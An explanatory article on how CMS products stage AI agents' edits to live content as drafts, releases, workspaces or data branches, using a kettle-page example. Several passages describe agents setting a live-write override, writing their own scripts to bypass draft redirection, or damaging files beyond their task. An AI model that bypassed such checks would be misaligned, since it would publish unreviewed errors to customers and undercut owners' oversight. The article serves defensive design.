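# Draft-by-default and staging for AI edits to live content

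## What drafts, published versions and staging areas are

Draft-by-default is a rule for AI systems that edit content people are already using, such as a shop's product pages or a company's help articles. The AI edits a working copy, called the draft, unless someone explicitly asks for a live write, which directly changes what the public sees. The rule is part of a wider practice called staging, in which changes stay out of public view until someone has checked them and decided to publish.

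Live content is whatever readers, customers or other programs are currently using. For example, a comparison site or the shop's own checkout may also use the price shown on a product page. A content management system (CMS) is software for storing, editing and publishing this content. WordPress is the best-known example, with 41.9% of the world's websites in late 2026, according to Clubic's *Automattic lance Spacefast, l'hébergeur qui permet de publier un site*.

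A CMS with drafts keeps at least two copies of a page. The published version is the copy that the public sees, and the draft is a copy that an editor can change without changing the published version. *Drafts and versions* explains that in Sanity, a commercial CMS, the two copies are separate documents linked by their identifiers. If the published kettle page has the identifier "kettle", its draft has the identifier "drafts.kettle". Ordinary visitors' requests never return the draft. When an editor publishes, Sanity copies the draft's content into the published document. But the draft doesn't lock the published document, so a script can still write directly to the published document before the draft is published.

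A staging area is any place that holds changes so people can preview and check them before publication. The smallest kind is a draft of a single page. Larger ones hold a group of pages that will be published together, or a working copy of an entire site.

### Where the separation comes from

Editors used drafts long before AI systems could edit anything. GOV.UK, the British government's website, is a large, well-documented example. Several thousand civil servants manage its content, according to *Improving GOV.UK Publishing* (2026) by dxw, a company that works on the site. *Workflow of content*, a 2017 guide to one of the site's publishing tools, already required human authors' content to be "created in a draft state".

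GOV.UK went further than a draft copy of each page and built a second, private site. *How the draft stack works* describes the mechanism. Every change goes to a draft store as soon as an editor saves it, and goes to the live store only when somebody publishes it. Published pages go to the draft store as well, as *Introducing the GOV.UK publishing platform in detail* (2016) notes, so an editor who opens the private site sees the whole of GOV.UK as it would look with the pending changes in place. (The government's developers are now replacing the live site's store of pre-packaged pages with a system that generates pages on request, so the two-store layout is best read as a description of the older design.)

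Content staging also has origins in test servers, which causes some confusion over terms. Developers usually test new code on a separate copy of a site, often called "staging", before releasing it to the public servers. GOV.UK has such environments too, and each contains its own draft site. A site can therefore have both a staging server for code and a draft area for content, and neither replaces the other. The discussion below is about content.

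The third ancestor is the branch. Programmers keep their code in version control, software that records every change. To try something, a programmer makes a branch, a parallel line of changes that leaves the main line untouched until someone merges the two. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to a company's data tables. An automated run reads the real data but writes its results to a branch. The system then merges them into the main line in one atomic operation, so either all of the results arrive or none do. In the paper's example, a first run updates two related tables and merges them. A second run updates the first table but fails before updating the second, so no merge happens, and anyone reading the main line still gets the matching pair from the first run.

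### What changed when agents could write

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling software tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model receives a request and a list of available tools, then returns a structured instruction, such as "replace this text in that file". An ordinary program carries out the instruction and sends the result back to the model, which then issues the next instruction. A single session can include hundreds of file operations.

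An agent can work on a website only if the site offers it tools. Many sites now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 for AI systems to call other software's tools. Some of these tools only read information, such as a site's list of posts or its visitor numbers, while others create or change content.

The second kind is recent. On WordPress.com, a large hosting service for WordPress sites, agent access was read-only from October 2025 and included writing from 20 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). By December 2026 the service had extended agent access to every plan, including the free one, according to Peduzzi's *Free WordPress MCP on WordPress.com for ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). It has its own rules about which edits start as drafts. Other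 CMS makers, including Contentful, Contentstack and Adobe, have moved in the same direction, according to Nicastro's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*.

The practical difference is scale. With write access, an AI can change hundreds of pages in response to one sentence from a site's owner. The Next Web gives the example of a single prompt that fills in the missing descriptions for every image in a site's media library. The web host SiteGround advertises that its agent can work through more than 200 product images and 800 text fields in an afternoon, which it estimates would take a week and a half by hand. That is a vendor's figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

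The slowness of manual editing helped people catch mistakes. A person who edits 200 pages by hand looks at each one and has days to notice a problem or hear about it from a colleague. An agent can repeat the same misreading on every page before anyone has opened the first.

The mistakes also may not look like mistakes. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 professional fields and pairs of editing tasks, the second reversing the first. In one pair, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them back in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original document, so any difference at the end is damage. The three best models still had 94 to 97% of the content after the first two edits, but had lost about 25% on average after 20.

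I would not apply those percentages to a product page, because newer models have replaced the ones in the test and splitting a ledger is harder than shortening a paragraph. The kind of errors is more relevant than their rate. Laban and colleagues found them to be sparse, severe and silent. Unlike a failure to load, which gets fixed within the hour, one wrong number on a page that reads well can stay up for months.

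### The path of an edit

Between the agent's first keystroke and the public page, a staged edit passes through seven steps.

1. Copy. The system creates a draft from the published version and records the base revision, the numbered state of the page that it copied.
2. Edit. The agent changes the draft, as often as it needs to. Readers see none of this.
3. Validate. Automatic checks run on the draft: whether every required field has something in it, for example, or whether every link leads somewhere. A draft that fails goes back to step 2.
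4. Review. Someone with the authority to do so looks at the draft, preferably as a preview of the finished page, and approves it or sends it back.
5. Check for drift. Drift is any change in the live version since step 1. The system finds out whether the page has moved on from the base revision, or whether it has moved on in a way that matters.
6. Publish. The draft's content becomes the published version.
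7. Undo, if needed. When an error surfaces after publication, someone restores an earlier version. This is a rollback.

Validation comes before review because an automated check takes almost no effort, while reviewers' attention is scarce. The drift check comes late because a draft may wait an hour or a week for approval, and an earlier comparison would miss any changes made during the wait.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends much the same sequence for laboratories, where a wrong write may move an instrument. It recommends that proposing a change and executing it be separate operations. Each approval should cover only a specific change to a specific target under specific conditions, and the system should check those conditions again just before execution.

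Real products often have fewer steps. Hygraph, another CMS, lets an editor choose between "Save" and "Save & Publish", and a review stage between draft and publication is an optional addition, according to Hygraph's *6.3 Understand content stages*. A site can therefore have drafts and still let an edit go from step 2 to step 6 in one click.

### What containment means

Any benefit from having an agent edit a draft instead of the live page comes from containing its mistakes, since it will make the same ones in either place. Containment means that fewer errors reach readers, and that those that do affect fewer pages and stay public for less time.

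These quantities can vary independently. Suppose an agent puts a wrong delivery charge on 200 pages and a colleague restores them all after ten minutes. The error reached many pages, but the total exposure is about 33 page-hours. A wrong charge on a single page that nobody notices for 30 days adds up to 720 page-hours. Which is worse depends on how many people visited and what they did there, so a claim that staging "reduces errors" is hard to assess without knowing which of these quantities staging reduces.

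Zhong and colleagues used similar distinctions in a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files on people's computers. For the 207 reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, they recorded how far the damage spread, whether the user noticed, and whether recovery was possible. Among reports that gave the relevant details, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out only later and 8% stayed unaware. Recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, some or all of the loss was permanent.

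Those cases involve local files, not web pages, and people tend to post about disasters more than near misses, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents do damage. They show why counting errors alone is a poor measure, since two agents can each make one mistake, and one user may need a minute to fix it while the other may have nothing left to restore.

### The kettle page

The following sections use one example. An online shop asks an agent to shorten the descriptions on 200 product pages, and one of those pages is for a kettle.

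The agent copies the kettle page at revision 17, when the price is £40. The copy contains everything on the page, including the description, price field and pictures. The agent then writes a shorter description, which calls the product "a £40 kettle with 14-day returns", although the shop's policy is 30 days.

The agent also leaves out the alt text for the kettle's photograph, a short description that screen-reading software speaks aloud for customers who can't see the picture. The shop's CMS requires this text. While tidying up the shop's media library, the agent deletes another image because it thinks the file is unused, although a different page is showing it.

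Meanwhile a colleague who doesn't know about the agent's job raises the kettle's price to £45 on the live page, creating revision 18. The agent's draft still has the old price in the copied price field and in the new sentence in the description.

Each fault tests a different part of the path. The missing alt text is an empty field, which validation can catch. The returns period is harder to catch because "14-day returns" is a well-formed phrase in the right place but is false, so checking it is a job for the reviewer. The price was correct when the agent copied the page and became wrong while the draft waited, which is a job for the drift check. The deleted image raises the question of what a draft can hold back and what anyone can undo afterwards. The image appears on a page that nobody asked the agent to edit, and a reviewer looking at the kettle draft has no obvious reason to open that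 page.

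## How an AI edit is sent to a draft by default

An agent's instruction such as "replace the description on the kettle page" could change either the draft or the live page. In some products the CMS decides which, whatever address the agent gives. In others the agent has to pick the draft itself, or a person decides by answering a question in a chat window. Unlike a rule the agent has to remember, a rule built into the CMS still works when the agent is careless.

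### Sanity changes the address

Programs can generate, rewrite, translate or patch documents in Sanity using a set of requests called Agent Actions. Each request specifies a document and what to do with it. An edit to the kettle page goes as follows.

1. The agent's request names "kettle", the published document, and includes an instruction to shorten the description.
2. Sanity looks for the page's draft, "drafts.kettle". If there is no such draft, it makes one from the published document. If there is one, it starts from that.
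3. The action changes the description in "drafts.kettle" and leaves "kettle" alone.
4. The response to the agent contains the identifier of the document that the action changed, in this case "drafts.kettle".

By default, Agent Actions never change a published document, according to Sanity's *Operations*. A request to create a document also produces a draft if it gives no identifier. The agent doesn't need to know that drafts exist. If it gives the published document's identifier, perhaps because that is the only one it has, the edit still goes to the draft.

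One of the two main exceptions is forcePublishedWrite, an optional field in the request. When it is set to "true", the action writes to exactly the identifier in the request, so a request that names "kettle" edits the live page. The override also has an effect that developers might not expect. According to Sanity's *Interface AgentActionSchema*, a request that names a draft no longer falls back on the published text if the draft doesn't exist.

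The other exception is in the schema, the site's definition of its content types and their fields. A developer can mark a type as liveEdit, so that documents of that type have no drafts and every edit is public. Agent Actions treat these documents as if the override were on. A request to edit one publishes the new text immediately, even though the request contains no override and looks the same as a request to edit an ordinary page.

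Two similar requests can end up in different places, so Sanity advises developers to check the identifier in the response. If it is "drafts.kettle", the change is waiting for someone to publish it. If it is "kettle", customers can already see it. A program can check the identifier after every write and stop the job if an edit goes live unexpectedly. The response arrives after the write, so this can't prevent the first mistake, but on a 200-page job it could mean one page is published by mistake instead of 200.

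### Wix keeps drafts in a second collection

Wix, a website builder, stores content in collections, which are much like tables. A shop might have one for products and another for articles. To support drafts, a collection needs the Draft Items plugin, which gives it a partner collection that holds only drafts. The partner of "products" would normally be named "products__drafts", but Wix's *CMS Draft & Publish Workflow*, a guide for agents, tells them to read the name from the plugin's settings rather than guess it.

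An item's state depends on which of the two collections contains it.

| State | In the published collection? | In the drafts collection? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | No | Yes | A new item that isn't on the site yet |
| PUBLISHED | Yes | No | A live item with no edit waiting |
| CHANGED | Yes | Yes | A live item with an edit waiting |

To edit the kettle page, the agent asks Wix to create a draft. Wix puts a full copy of the published item into the drafts collection under the same item identifier. The agent shortens the description in that copy, and the item's status becomes CHANGED. Publishing replaces the published item's data with the draft's data, deletes the draft, and returns the status to PUBLISHED. If someone deletes the draft instead, the edit is abandoned and the live page stays as it was.

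The order of the first two steps matters. Wix warns that if an agent sends only the field it wants to change, without first making the copy, the draft can be missing the other fields. Since publishing replaces the item's data, approving a shorter description could then remove the live kettle's price and photograph. A reviewer who read only the description would not notice. Copying everything first avoids the problem, but it also puts the £40 price into the draft, where it can go out of date.

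Wix has no combined view of the two collections, so an agent that checks its work by reading the published collection will find the old description. It might mistake this for a failed save and try again. Even the right collection can briefly return old data after a write, unless the agent asks for an up-to-date read.

If nobody has installed the plugin, there is no drafts collection to hold pending edits, so every insertion and update goes live immediately. An agent has to inspect the collection before its first write to find out whether its edits will be saved as drafts or go live. Wix therefore has draft-by-default only where a person has switched it on, and a shop could easily have it for articles but not for products.

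Whoever removes the plugin must choose whether Wix should refuse the removal if any drafts exist, discard the drafts, or publish them over the live items. With 200 descriptions still waiting for review, publishing the drafts would put all of them on the site at once.

### WordPress.com drafts new posts but not edits

WordPress.com gave AI agents write access in March 2026. Nicastro reported that new posts and pages start as drafts. For existing ones, the company promised in its announcement, *Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, and Other AI Agents Can Now Take Direct Action* (2026), that users would have to confirm every action and would get a clear notice before a change to published content went live immediately.

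If the shop's owner asks for a new article about kettles, the AI saves it as a draft. If the owner instead wants a shorter description on the existing kettle page, the AI asks for approval, and customers see the new text as soon as the owner says yes.

The way WordPress stores posts probably explains much of this. A post is normally one record with a status, such as "draft" or "published". Saving a new post as a draft is easy, but changing a published post to a draft would take it off the site, so holding back an edit to it requires a second copy. One workaround is for the agent to put its proposed text in a new draft, but somebody then has to copy the text into the published post by hand, because publishing the draft would create a second kettle page.

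WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large organisations, also treats creating and updating posts differently. Its *WordPress MCP tools* describes the tool for creating posts as "Draft by default, unless publish is explicit". The entry for the updating tool warns that publishing takes effect immediately and recommends fetching the post first to confirm its status.

This protects new posts, which are less risky than edits to existing pages because they have no readers yet. An existing product page already has visitors, links from elsewhere and perhaps a comparison site that reads its price every hour.

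The rules seem to have loosened since March in a different respect, as the agent may no longer have to ask before every change. *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents*, a WordPress.com support guide reviewed on 20 May 2026, still said that the agent asks for confirmation before every write. It also said that enabling agent access for a single site turns on the reading tools but leaves the writing tools off. In October, Peduzzi (2026) wrote in *Four Website Chores Your AI Agent Can Help With*, on the company's blog, that the agent always checks with the user before changing anything. But according to Anthropic's *WordPress*, the undated directory entry for the WordPress connector, the owner decides for each site whether the agent "asks before every change or goes ahead on its own".

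Confirmation probably began as a fixed rule and is now a setting, with asking perhaps still the default. None of these documents mentions a new draft stage for edits to published posts. If there still isn't one, an owner who turns off confirmation removes the only check before the agent's edits to published posts go live, and may not realise it, since new posts will still arrive as drafts.

### Asking in chat before saving

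Other companies also show a proposed change in the chat and wait for the user to respond. Sitecore, a CMS for large organisations, has one of the more careful versions. Its *Review AI-proposed changes in the Chat interface* describes a card that shows the current values beside the proposed ones, sometimes with the old text crossed out. The user can correct the new text on the card, skip a single change, decline everything or apply what remains. Applying saves the changes, and publishing them is a separate step.

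Adobe Experience Manager, another CMS for large companies, also separates saving from publishing, but lets the user do both in one conversation. In the walkthrough in Adobe's *Keep content current and ship updates faster*, a user asks for better wording on the buttons at the top of a home page. The AI proposes some and asks before writing anything. The user confirms, then types a request to publish the changes and share the address. Adobe tells users to review each proposal before approving it, "especially on live pages". Still, the whole exchange could take a minute, and nobody needs to open the page during it. (The same tools can also bundle a session's edits into a group for later publication.)

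Confirmation in chat helps catch misunderstandings early. If the agent has taken "the kettle pages" to mean everything in the kitchen department, the owner can stop it before it writes anything. Confirmation also suits tiny edits, such as adding a missing comma, which few people want to put through a review queue. Because the edit is saved moments after the agent asks, the live page has little time to change in between.

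Unlike a preview in chat, a stored draft outlasts the conversation, so a colleague who knows the returns policy can open it the next morning. Only the person in the chat sees the preview, and that is usually the person who asked for the edit, who may not know whether the shop allows returns within 14 days or 30.

The system can also show a draft as a finished page. Someone scrolling through that preview might notice that the new description contradicts a returns notice further down, which they couldn't see on a card with only two text fields. Automatic checks can examine the complete document, and the system can record which revision the draft was based on so that it can be compared with the live page later.

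Systems also differ in what they ask the person to approve. On WordPress.com, as The Next Web described the March version, the agent explains what it plans to do and asks for permission. An explanation such as "I'll shorten the description on the kettle page" could be true even if the edit also introduced a false returns period. Sitecore's card largely avoids this problem by showing the old and new text. A draft goes further because the reviewer reads the same stored text that the system later publishes, provided nobody changes it in the meantime.

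The advantage of drafts over confirmation in chat grows with the size of the job. For 200 product pages, confirmation in chat means either 200 questions, which few people will read with equal care, or one question that can't show much of any single page. Drafts require just as much reading, but several people can share it and take breaks.

WPVibe, a WordPress plugin, uses a different test for when to ask. In Search Engine Journal's *New WordPress Plugin Safely And Easily Connects AI To Your Website*, its founder, John Turner, explains that the AI goes ahead with anything that can be undone and meets a barrier only when an action is destructive or permanent. The plugin handles design work more cautiously, building a new theme privately and providing a preview link.

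Reversibility is a sensible test of whether an edit is safe for the owner's data, but it works poorly for readers. A wrong price is very easy to reverse, yet it misleads every customer who sees it until someone notices. Being able to undo the edit makes the repair faster, but most of the exposure may come before anyone notices the mistake.

### Content that has no draft form

A system that saves AI edits as drafts by default may not do so for everything an agent can change. WordPress.com's March release added 19 write operations covering posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media, according to webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026). The draft default covers new posts and pages. A category has no draft form in WordPress, so if an agent renames one, the new name appears wherever the site lists it.

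Content without drafts often consists of small records that many pages share. Sanity's example of a live-only type is an author profile, which may appear on every article the author has written. A shop might similarly keep its returns policy as one short record that all 200 product pages display. If that record is live-only and the agent wrongly changes the returns period from 30 days to 14, a single write puts the error on all 200 pages, while edits to the much longer product descriptions are held in drafts.

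Before giving an agent write access, a team can find the content types that publish immediately and either turn on drafts for them or keep the agent from editing them. Sanity also lets developers mark individual fields as read-only, which prevents the action that generates content from changing them.

### An override that the agent can set

The exception for explicit requests has a weakness because a field like forcePublishedWrite records only that a live write was requested, not whether the shop's owner wanted it or the agent chose it for convenience.

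The default's reliability depends largely on who writes the request. If a developer has written the code and the model supplies only the new wording, the developer controls the override. If the agent fills in the whole request, it can also set the override. An agent told to "make sure the new descriptions are showing on the site" has a plausible reason to do so, without any malice or malfunction. In WordPress VIP's tool for new posts, an explicit request to publish is likewise enough to replace the default.

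The simplest fix is to give the agent a tool with no option to override the draft default. Composio's *WordPress.com* lists a tool that creates a private draft post and never publishes it. A companion tool deletes a post only after checking that it is still a draft. A developer using Sanity could do something similar by wrapping the Agent Actions in a tool that always omits the override.

Sanity's redirection to drafts only works if the agent has no other way to edit the document. The redirection is a feature of Agent Actions, and ordinary scripts can still change the document directly. An agent that can write and run its own scripts with the site's credentials could therefore bypass the redirection unless permissions prevent it.

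### Sharing a draft with a person

A Sanity document can have only one draft, which people and agents share. Suppose a colleague has started a paragraph on the kettle page announcing a free descaling kit, but stopped halfway because nobody has agreed the dates. The agent's request names "kettle", so Sanity finds the existing draft, and the agent shortens a description that includes the unfinished offer. The reviewer sees a neat, short text, assumes the offer was already public, and publishes the draft.

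Starting from the existing draft is usually right, since the alternative is to ignore or overwrite somebody's work. Some requests do overwrite it. Sanity's createOrReplace operation replaces any document that already has the identifier in the request, so using it on "drafts.kettle" would delete the colleague's paragraph. Wix can also overwrite a draft when someone takes a live item off the site, because by default it makes a new draft from the published text and replaces any existing one.

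An agent can avoid most of this by checking for existing drafts before it starts and leaving those pages to a person. A 200-page job may have only a few such pages. Sanity's content releases are another way to avoid it, because each release can hold its own copy of a page.

### The kettle page under each set of rules

The agent's description contains the false phrase "14-day returns". How soon customers could read it depends equally on the product and its settings.

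| System and settings | Where the agent's text goes | When customers can first see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity, default | The draft | When someone publishes the draft |
| Sanity, with the override or a live-only type | The published page | Immediately |
| Wix, with the drafts plugin | The drafts collection | When someone publishes the draft |
| Wix, without the plugin | The published item | Immediately |
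| WordPress.com, asking first | The published page | As soon as the owner says yes |
| WordPress.com, going ahead on its own | The published page, if the March rule on edits still applies | Immediately |
| Sitecore | The saved item, once the user applies the change | When someone publishes the item |
| Adobe | The saved page, once the user confirms | When someone publishes it, possibly in the same chat |

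The outcome in the first row depends on how the colleague raises the price to £45. If a script updates the published document directly, the live page shows £45 while the agent's draft still contains £40. But the colleague may well use Sanity's ordinary editing screen, where edits go into the document's one draft, which already contains the agent's new description. The colleague, intending only to change the price, enters £45 in the price field and clicks "Publish". Sanity then copies the whole draft to the live page, including a description that still calls the product "a £40 kettle with 14-day returns".

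## Staging many changes together and publishing them at once

A separate draft for each page works well when the pages don't depend on each other. But suppose the shop also asks the agent to write a returns policy page and link to it from all 200 product pages. The agent now has 201 drafts. If someone publishes the kettle page before the policy page, the kettle page's link leads to an error message.

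Publishing the policy page first avoids that, but some changes have no safe order. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, and the period appears on every product page, the site contradicts itself until the last page is published. If the process stops after page 120, the contradiction remains until somebody notices.

A change set is a group of staged changes that people review and publish together. Different products call it a release, a workspace or a branch. With atomic publication, either all the changes become visible or none do. If publication fails partway through, the old site stays in place. A customer who arrives during publication sees either the old pages or the new ones, never a mixture. Products differ in how fully they achieve this, and in whether a change set covers some documents, an entire application or a company's data tables.

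### Sanity's content releases

Sanity calls a change set a content release. An editor or a program creates a release, adds documents to it, edits them there and publishes them all with one command, according to Sanity's *Content Releases user guide*. Each release has its own copy of its documents. If the release's internal name is "returns", its copy of the kettle page has the identifier "versions.returns.kettle", following the pattern in Sanity's *Content release document flow*. Editing this copy doesn't change the published "kettle" or the ordinary draft "drafts.kettle".

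Sanity normally makes the release copy from the published version, so a colleague's half-written offer of a free descaling kit stays in the ordinary draft and doesn't appear in the agent's text.

A release also gives reviewers a better preview. Someone checking the kettle page can follow its link to the new, unpublished policy page and notice that the policy gives 30 days while the description gives 14. Sanity builds this preview in layers, starting with the published pages and adding ordinary drafts and any releases due earlier. A page can therefore look right only because of somebody else's unpublished change. Editors can check for this by hiding individual earlier releases.

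The release can go live immediately or at a set time. Once someone schedules it, Sanity locks the copies, so nobody can alter the approved text without first cancelling the schedule. If publication fails, the release becomes editable again and Sanity records the reason.

A release can hold up to 1,000 documents and 100 MB of text and data, so the shop's 201 pages should fit easily. But Sanity publishes releases in batches, and the user guide warns that in larger releases individual documents may go live after small delays. It recommends smaller releases for documents that depend on each other. According to a comment in Sanity's client code, however, queries return the new content at once, and Sanity then rewrites the stored documents, keeping them locked until it finishes. Both accounts could be true if some programs wait for the rewritten documents. A shop that can't tolerate even a brief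 mix of old and new content would do better to follow the guide.

Content releases are available only on certain Enterprise plans. Developers can also publish several pages together by sending the instructions in one request. Sanity's *Actions API reference* describes such a request as a single transaction, so if one page fails to publish, Sanity cancels the others.

Sanity's AI assistant, Content Agent, automatically stages all its edits as drafts in a bundle, according to Sanity's *Content Agent quick start guide*. The guide suggests testing a bulk prompt on a single document first.

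Publishing a release doesn't remove the original draft if the agent started in "drafts.kettle" and someone then copied the text into the release. Months later, a colleague could open that draft, fix a typo and publish it, putting the old description back. Sanity offers to discard such drafts when it publishes the release, but this also deletes any unfinished work in them. Starting the edit inside the release avoids the problem.

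### Drupal Workspaces and the Tool Belt module

Drupal, an open-source CMS, calls its change sets workspaces. After an editor switches to a workspace, Drupal saves that editor's changes there instead of on the live site. Publishing the workspace sends all those changes live. Tag1, a company that helped build the feature, has tested a single workspace with more than 1,000 changed items.

Tag1's *Building Safer AI Workflows in Drupal with Tool Belt and Workspaces* (August 2026) described how agents can use workspaces through Tool Belt, an add-on module. In its example, an editor asks for an article about an event. One agent handles the conversation and passes the work to two others. The workspace agent finds or creates a suitable workspace and switches to it, and the content agent writes and saves the article. The editor then gets a temporary preview link and a list of everything in the workspace,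 and decides whether to publish.

The list is useful because an agent may reuse an existing workspace. If a colleague has already put a half-finished sale in it, publishing the agent's article would publish the sale as well.

This protection depends on the agents using the tools in the right order. The module's page, *Tool Belt*, lists "Save entity" and "Delete entity" separately from "Switch workspace" (an entity is an item such as an article), and it doesn't mention a rule that an agent must switch before saving. In Tag1's example, the assistant asks the editor whether to use a workspace, and the agents divide the work according to their prompts. Tool Belt therefore makes staging possible but apparently doesn't require it. If an agent saves without switching while the live site is active, its edit would go live, and the save would probably look no different to the agent.

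Tag1's stated aim is stricter. In March, VanZile (2026) wrote in *Building the Governance Layer* that agents should propose changes in isolated branches for humans to approve. Ajit S (2026), the developer of the workspace tools, allowed exceptions in the conference summary *Beyond content staging*, writing that agents' changes should not go directly to the live site "unless intended".

Permissions prevent accidental live edits more reliably than a prompt does. *Workspaces Access*, a separate Drupal module, requires explicit permission to create, edit or delete content on the live site. If the agent's account lacks that permission and the agent doesn't switch workspaces first, its edit should fail with an error instead of going public.

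The agent can also publish changes. On Drupal's issue tracker, the same developer, posting as ajits, listed a tool for publishing workspaces as something to "check if required", then added it. Tag1's workflow again relies on instructions to make the assistant ask the editor before using the tool. The software is still new. In July 2026, the module's page listed 55 sites using it and no supported stable release.

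### Lovable's drafts of a whole application

Some changes affect more than content. If a hairdresser adds a deposit to an online booking form, the form, the payment step and the database table that stores bookings all have to change together. If only the form were staged, it would send deposits to a table that has no place to store them.

Lovable, a service that builds apps from chat instructions, introduced drafts of entire apps in November 2026. According to Lovable's *Now you can explore any idea in parallel without touching what's live* (2026), each draft is a full copy of the app with its own chat and preview, plus its own database and other server software when needed. Users can open several drafts and compare them side by side.

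Lovable fills each draft with example data, so a new booking page appears with a busy calendar. When a user accepts or deletes the draft, Lovable clears any data added during testing. Accepting the deposit feature adds it to the app without adding 50 invented bookings to the real customers' records. However, the new page may still fail on real data, such as a booking from three years ago with an empty field that no invented booking has.

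Clearing the data suits changes to how an app works, but it could surprise someone using a draft to edit content. Suppose the kettle shop runs on Lovable and keeps its product descriptions in the database. The agent's 200 new descriptions might count as data added in the draft and disappear when the owner accepts the draft. The owner could check by testing one description first.

Accepting a draft and publishing it are separate steps. Accepting adds the changes to the project, which is the owner's main working version, but customers don't see them until someone publishes the project. Before then, the owner can use the project's history to restore the version from before acceptance.

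The pause also helps when there are several drafts. One might add a deposit to the booking form while another removes the payment page. Each works in its own copy, but the two fail when combined. The owner can try the combined version before any customer does.

### GitLake's branches for data tables

Companies have a similar problem with data that other programs read. Suppose the shop sends its prices to a comparison site every night. A pipeline (a program that runs a series of steps) updates a price table, uses it to calculate a discount table, and then builds a third table for the comparison site. If the pipeline crashes after the first step, the price table has the kettle at £45 while the comparison site still receives £40.

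*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* proposed running such jobs on a branch. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the data company Bauplan does this in its product, which stores large tables for analysis.

1. Commit. The storage format already records the state of each table as a snapshot. After every change, GitLake also records a commit, a list that matches every table to its snapshot at that moment.
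2. Branch. A branch is a movable pointer to a commit. An agent's new branch starts at the same commit as the main branch, which the company's other programs read. When the agent writes something, only its own branch moves to a new commit.
3. Merge. To publish the work, GitLake adds a commit to the main branch with the updated snapshots. This changes only the catalogue, the record of which files make up each table, so even very large tables can all switch at once.
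4. Temporary branch. GitLake opens one automatically for every pipeline run, merges it on success, and leaves it open after a failure so that someone can investigate.

In GitLake, the command that runs a pipeline also stages its output, so an agent doesn't have to remember to do it, as the agents in the Drupal example do. Sheng and colleagues describe the merge into the main branch as the point where people review agents' work, but their sample program merges as soon as the run succeeds and an automatic check passes. A company that wants human approval before the merge has to require it.

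The team also tested the design with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break a rule. It found a sequence that gets around the protection. A pipeline fails after updating its first table, leaving its temporary branch open with a mix of new and old tables. Another agent starts a branch from that point and later merges it into the main branch. The merge works as designed and publishes all the mismatched tables at once.

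Atomic publication publishes whatever is in the change set, even if the set is incomplete. GitLake could fix this problem by banning branches that start from other branches, but such branches can be useful. For example, an agent could branch from the failed run, fix the fault and continue from the second table without recalculating the first. Sheng and colleagues leave the problem for future work and describe the model's findings as preliminary.

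Creating branches is fast in production. Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands a week, 95% of them in about 80 milliseconds or less. Only about ten in every 100,000 attempted merges conflict, but that rate probably wouldn't carry over to a website. Bauplan's tables are the output of code, so conflicts arise only when people or agents change the same code at the same time, whereas a shop's staff and its agent may both edit the kettle page on an ordinary afternoon.

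Sheng and colleagues expect human review to become the bottleneck, since agents can produce branches much faster than people can check them. They have experimented with letting users query several branches at once, so they can get a provisional answer before anyone has decided which version of a table is correct.

### What branches cost

Many systems use copy-on-write to avoid duplicating all the data for each branch. A branch stores only what differs from its parent, so a new branch of a catalogue with 10,000 products takes up almost no space. When the agent changes the kettle's description, the system writes a new copy of the piece of storage containing it, and the branch keeps sharing everything else with its parent.

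Some systems copy blocks of 4 to 64 kilobytes, so changing one digit of a price can mean copying thousands of characters. Adding a column to a table and filling it in is a single edit, but it affects every piece of the table because it changes every row.

Copy-on-write saves space, but it can make other operations slower. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) measured this for databases under five workloads modelled on what agents do. In each workload, the test program repeatedly created a branch, changed some data, ran queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deleted the branch. None of the six systems and methods tested completed all five workloads within two hours each.

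The two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt, had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to start. It took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt runs all its branches on one server and stores the data in a tree that it has to search for every query. As branches and changes accumulated, its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. (Some of Neon's delay came from the network, because Ang and colleagues used its hosted service but ran Dolt on their own server.)

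| Workload | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|
| Developing software | 25 of 100 steps | Completed |
| Reproducing a past failure | Completed | Completed |
| Cleaning data | 26 of 200 steps | Completed |
| Searching a tree of possible plans | 33 of 1,000 steps | 170 of 1,000 steps |
| Simulating many possible futures | 348 of 1,000 steps | Unfinished, with no count available |

Neon's service allowed only 20 active branches at a time, which stopped it early in three of the workloads. The simulation had up to 1,000 branches open at once, and Dolt's reads became so slow that it didn't shut down properly at the time limit. An ordinary PostgreSQL database could handle the simulation with its built-in transactions, because that workload discards each branch right after evaluating it. But those transactions can't keep several alternatives open for comparison, or hold one overnight for a reviewer.

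This overhead matters little for the kettle job, which needs one branch containing 201 changed pages. When Ang and colleagues read from a single branch, neither Neon nor Dolt slowed down as the number of other branches grew. The overhead would matter more if hundreds of agents were trying rival versions of the shop's catalogue at once. GitLake's fast branches are consistent with these results, since BranchBench tested databases that handle many small updates, while GitLake stores large tables for analysis.

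### When one page holds up the rest

Grouping changes lets one bad page block all the others. If the shop publishes either all 201 pages or none, the missing alt text on the kettle page keeps 200 finished pages off the site.

Strapi, another CMS, lets editors choose what happens when some entries in a release aren't ready. By default, one unready entry stops the whole release, according to Strapi's *Releases*. Clicking "Publish" won't work, and a scheduled release will fail. If it was scheduled for midnight, staff may not find out until morning. The alternative setting publishes the ready entries and skips the rest. Strapi then marks the release "Partial", lists why each entry was skipped, and can put the skipped entries into a new release.

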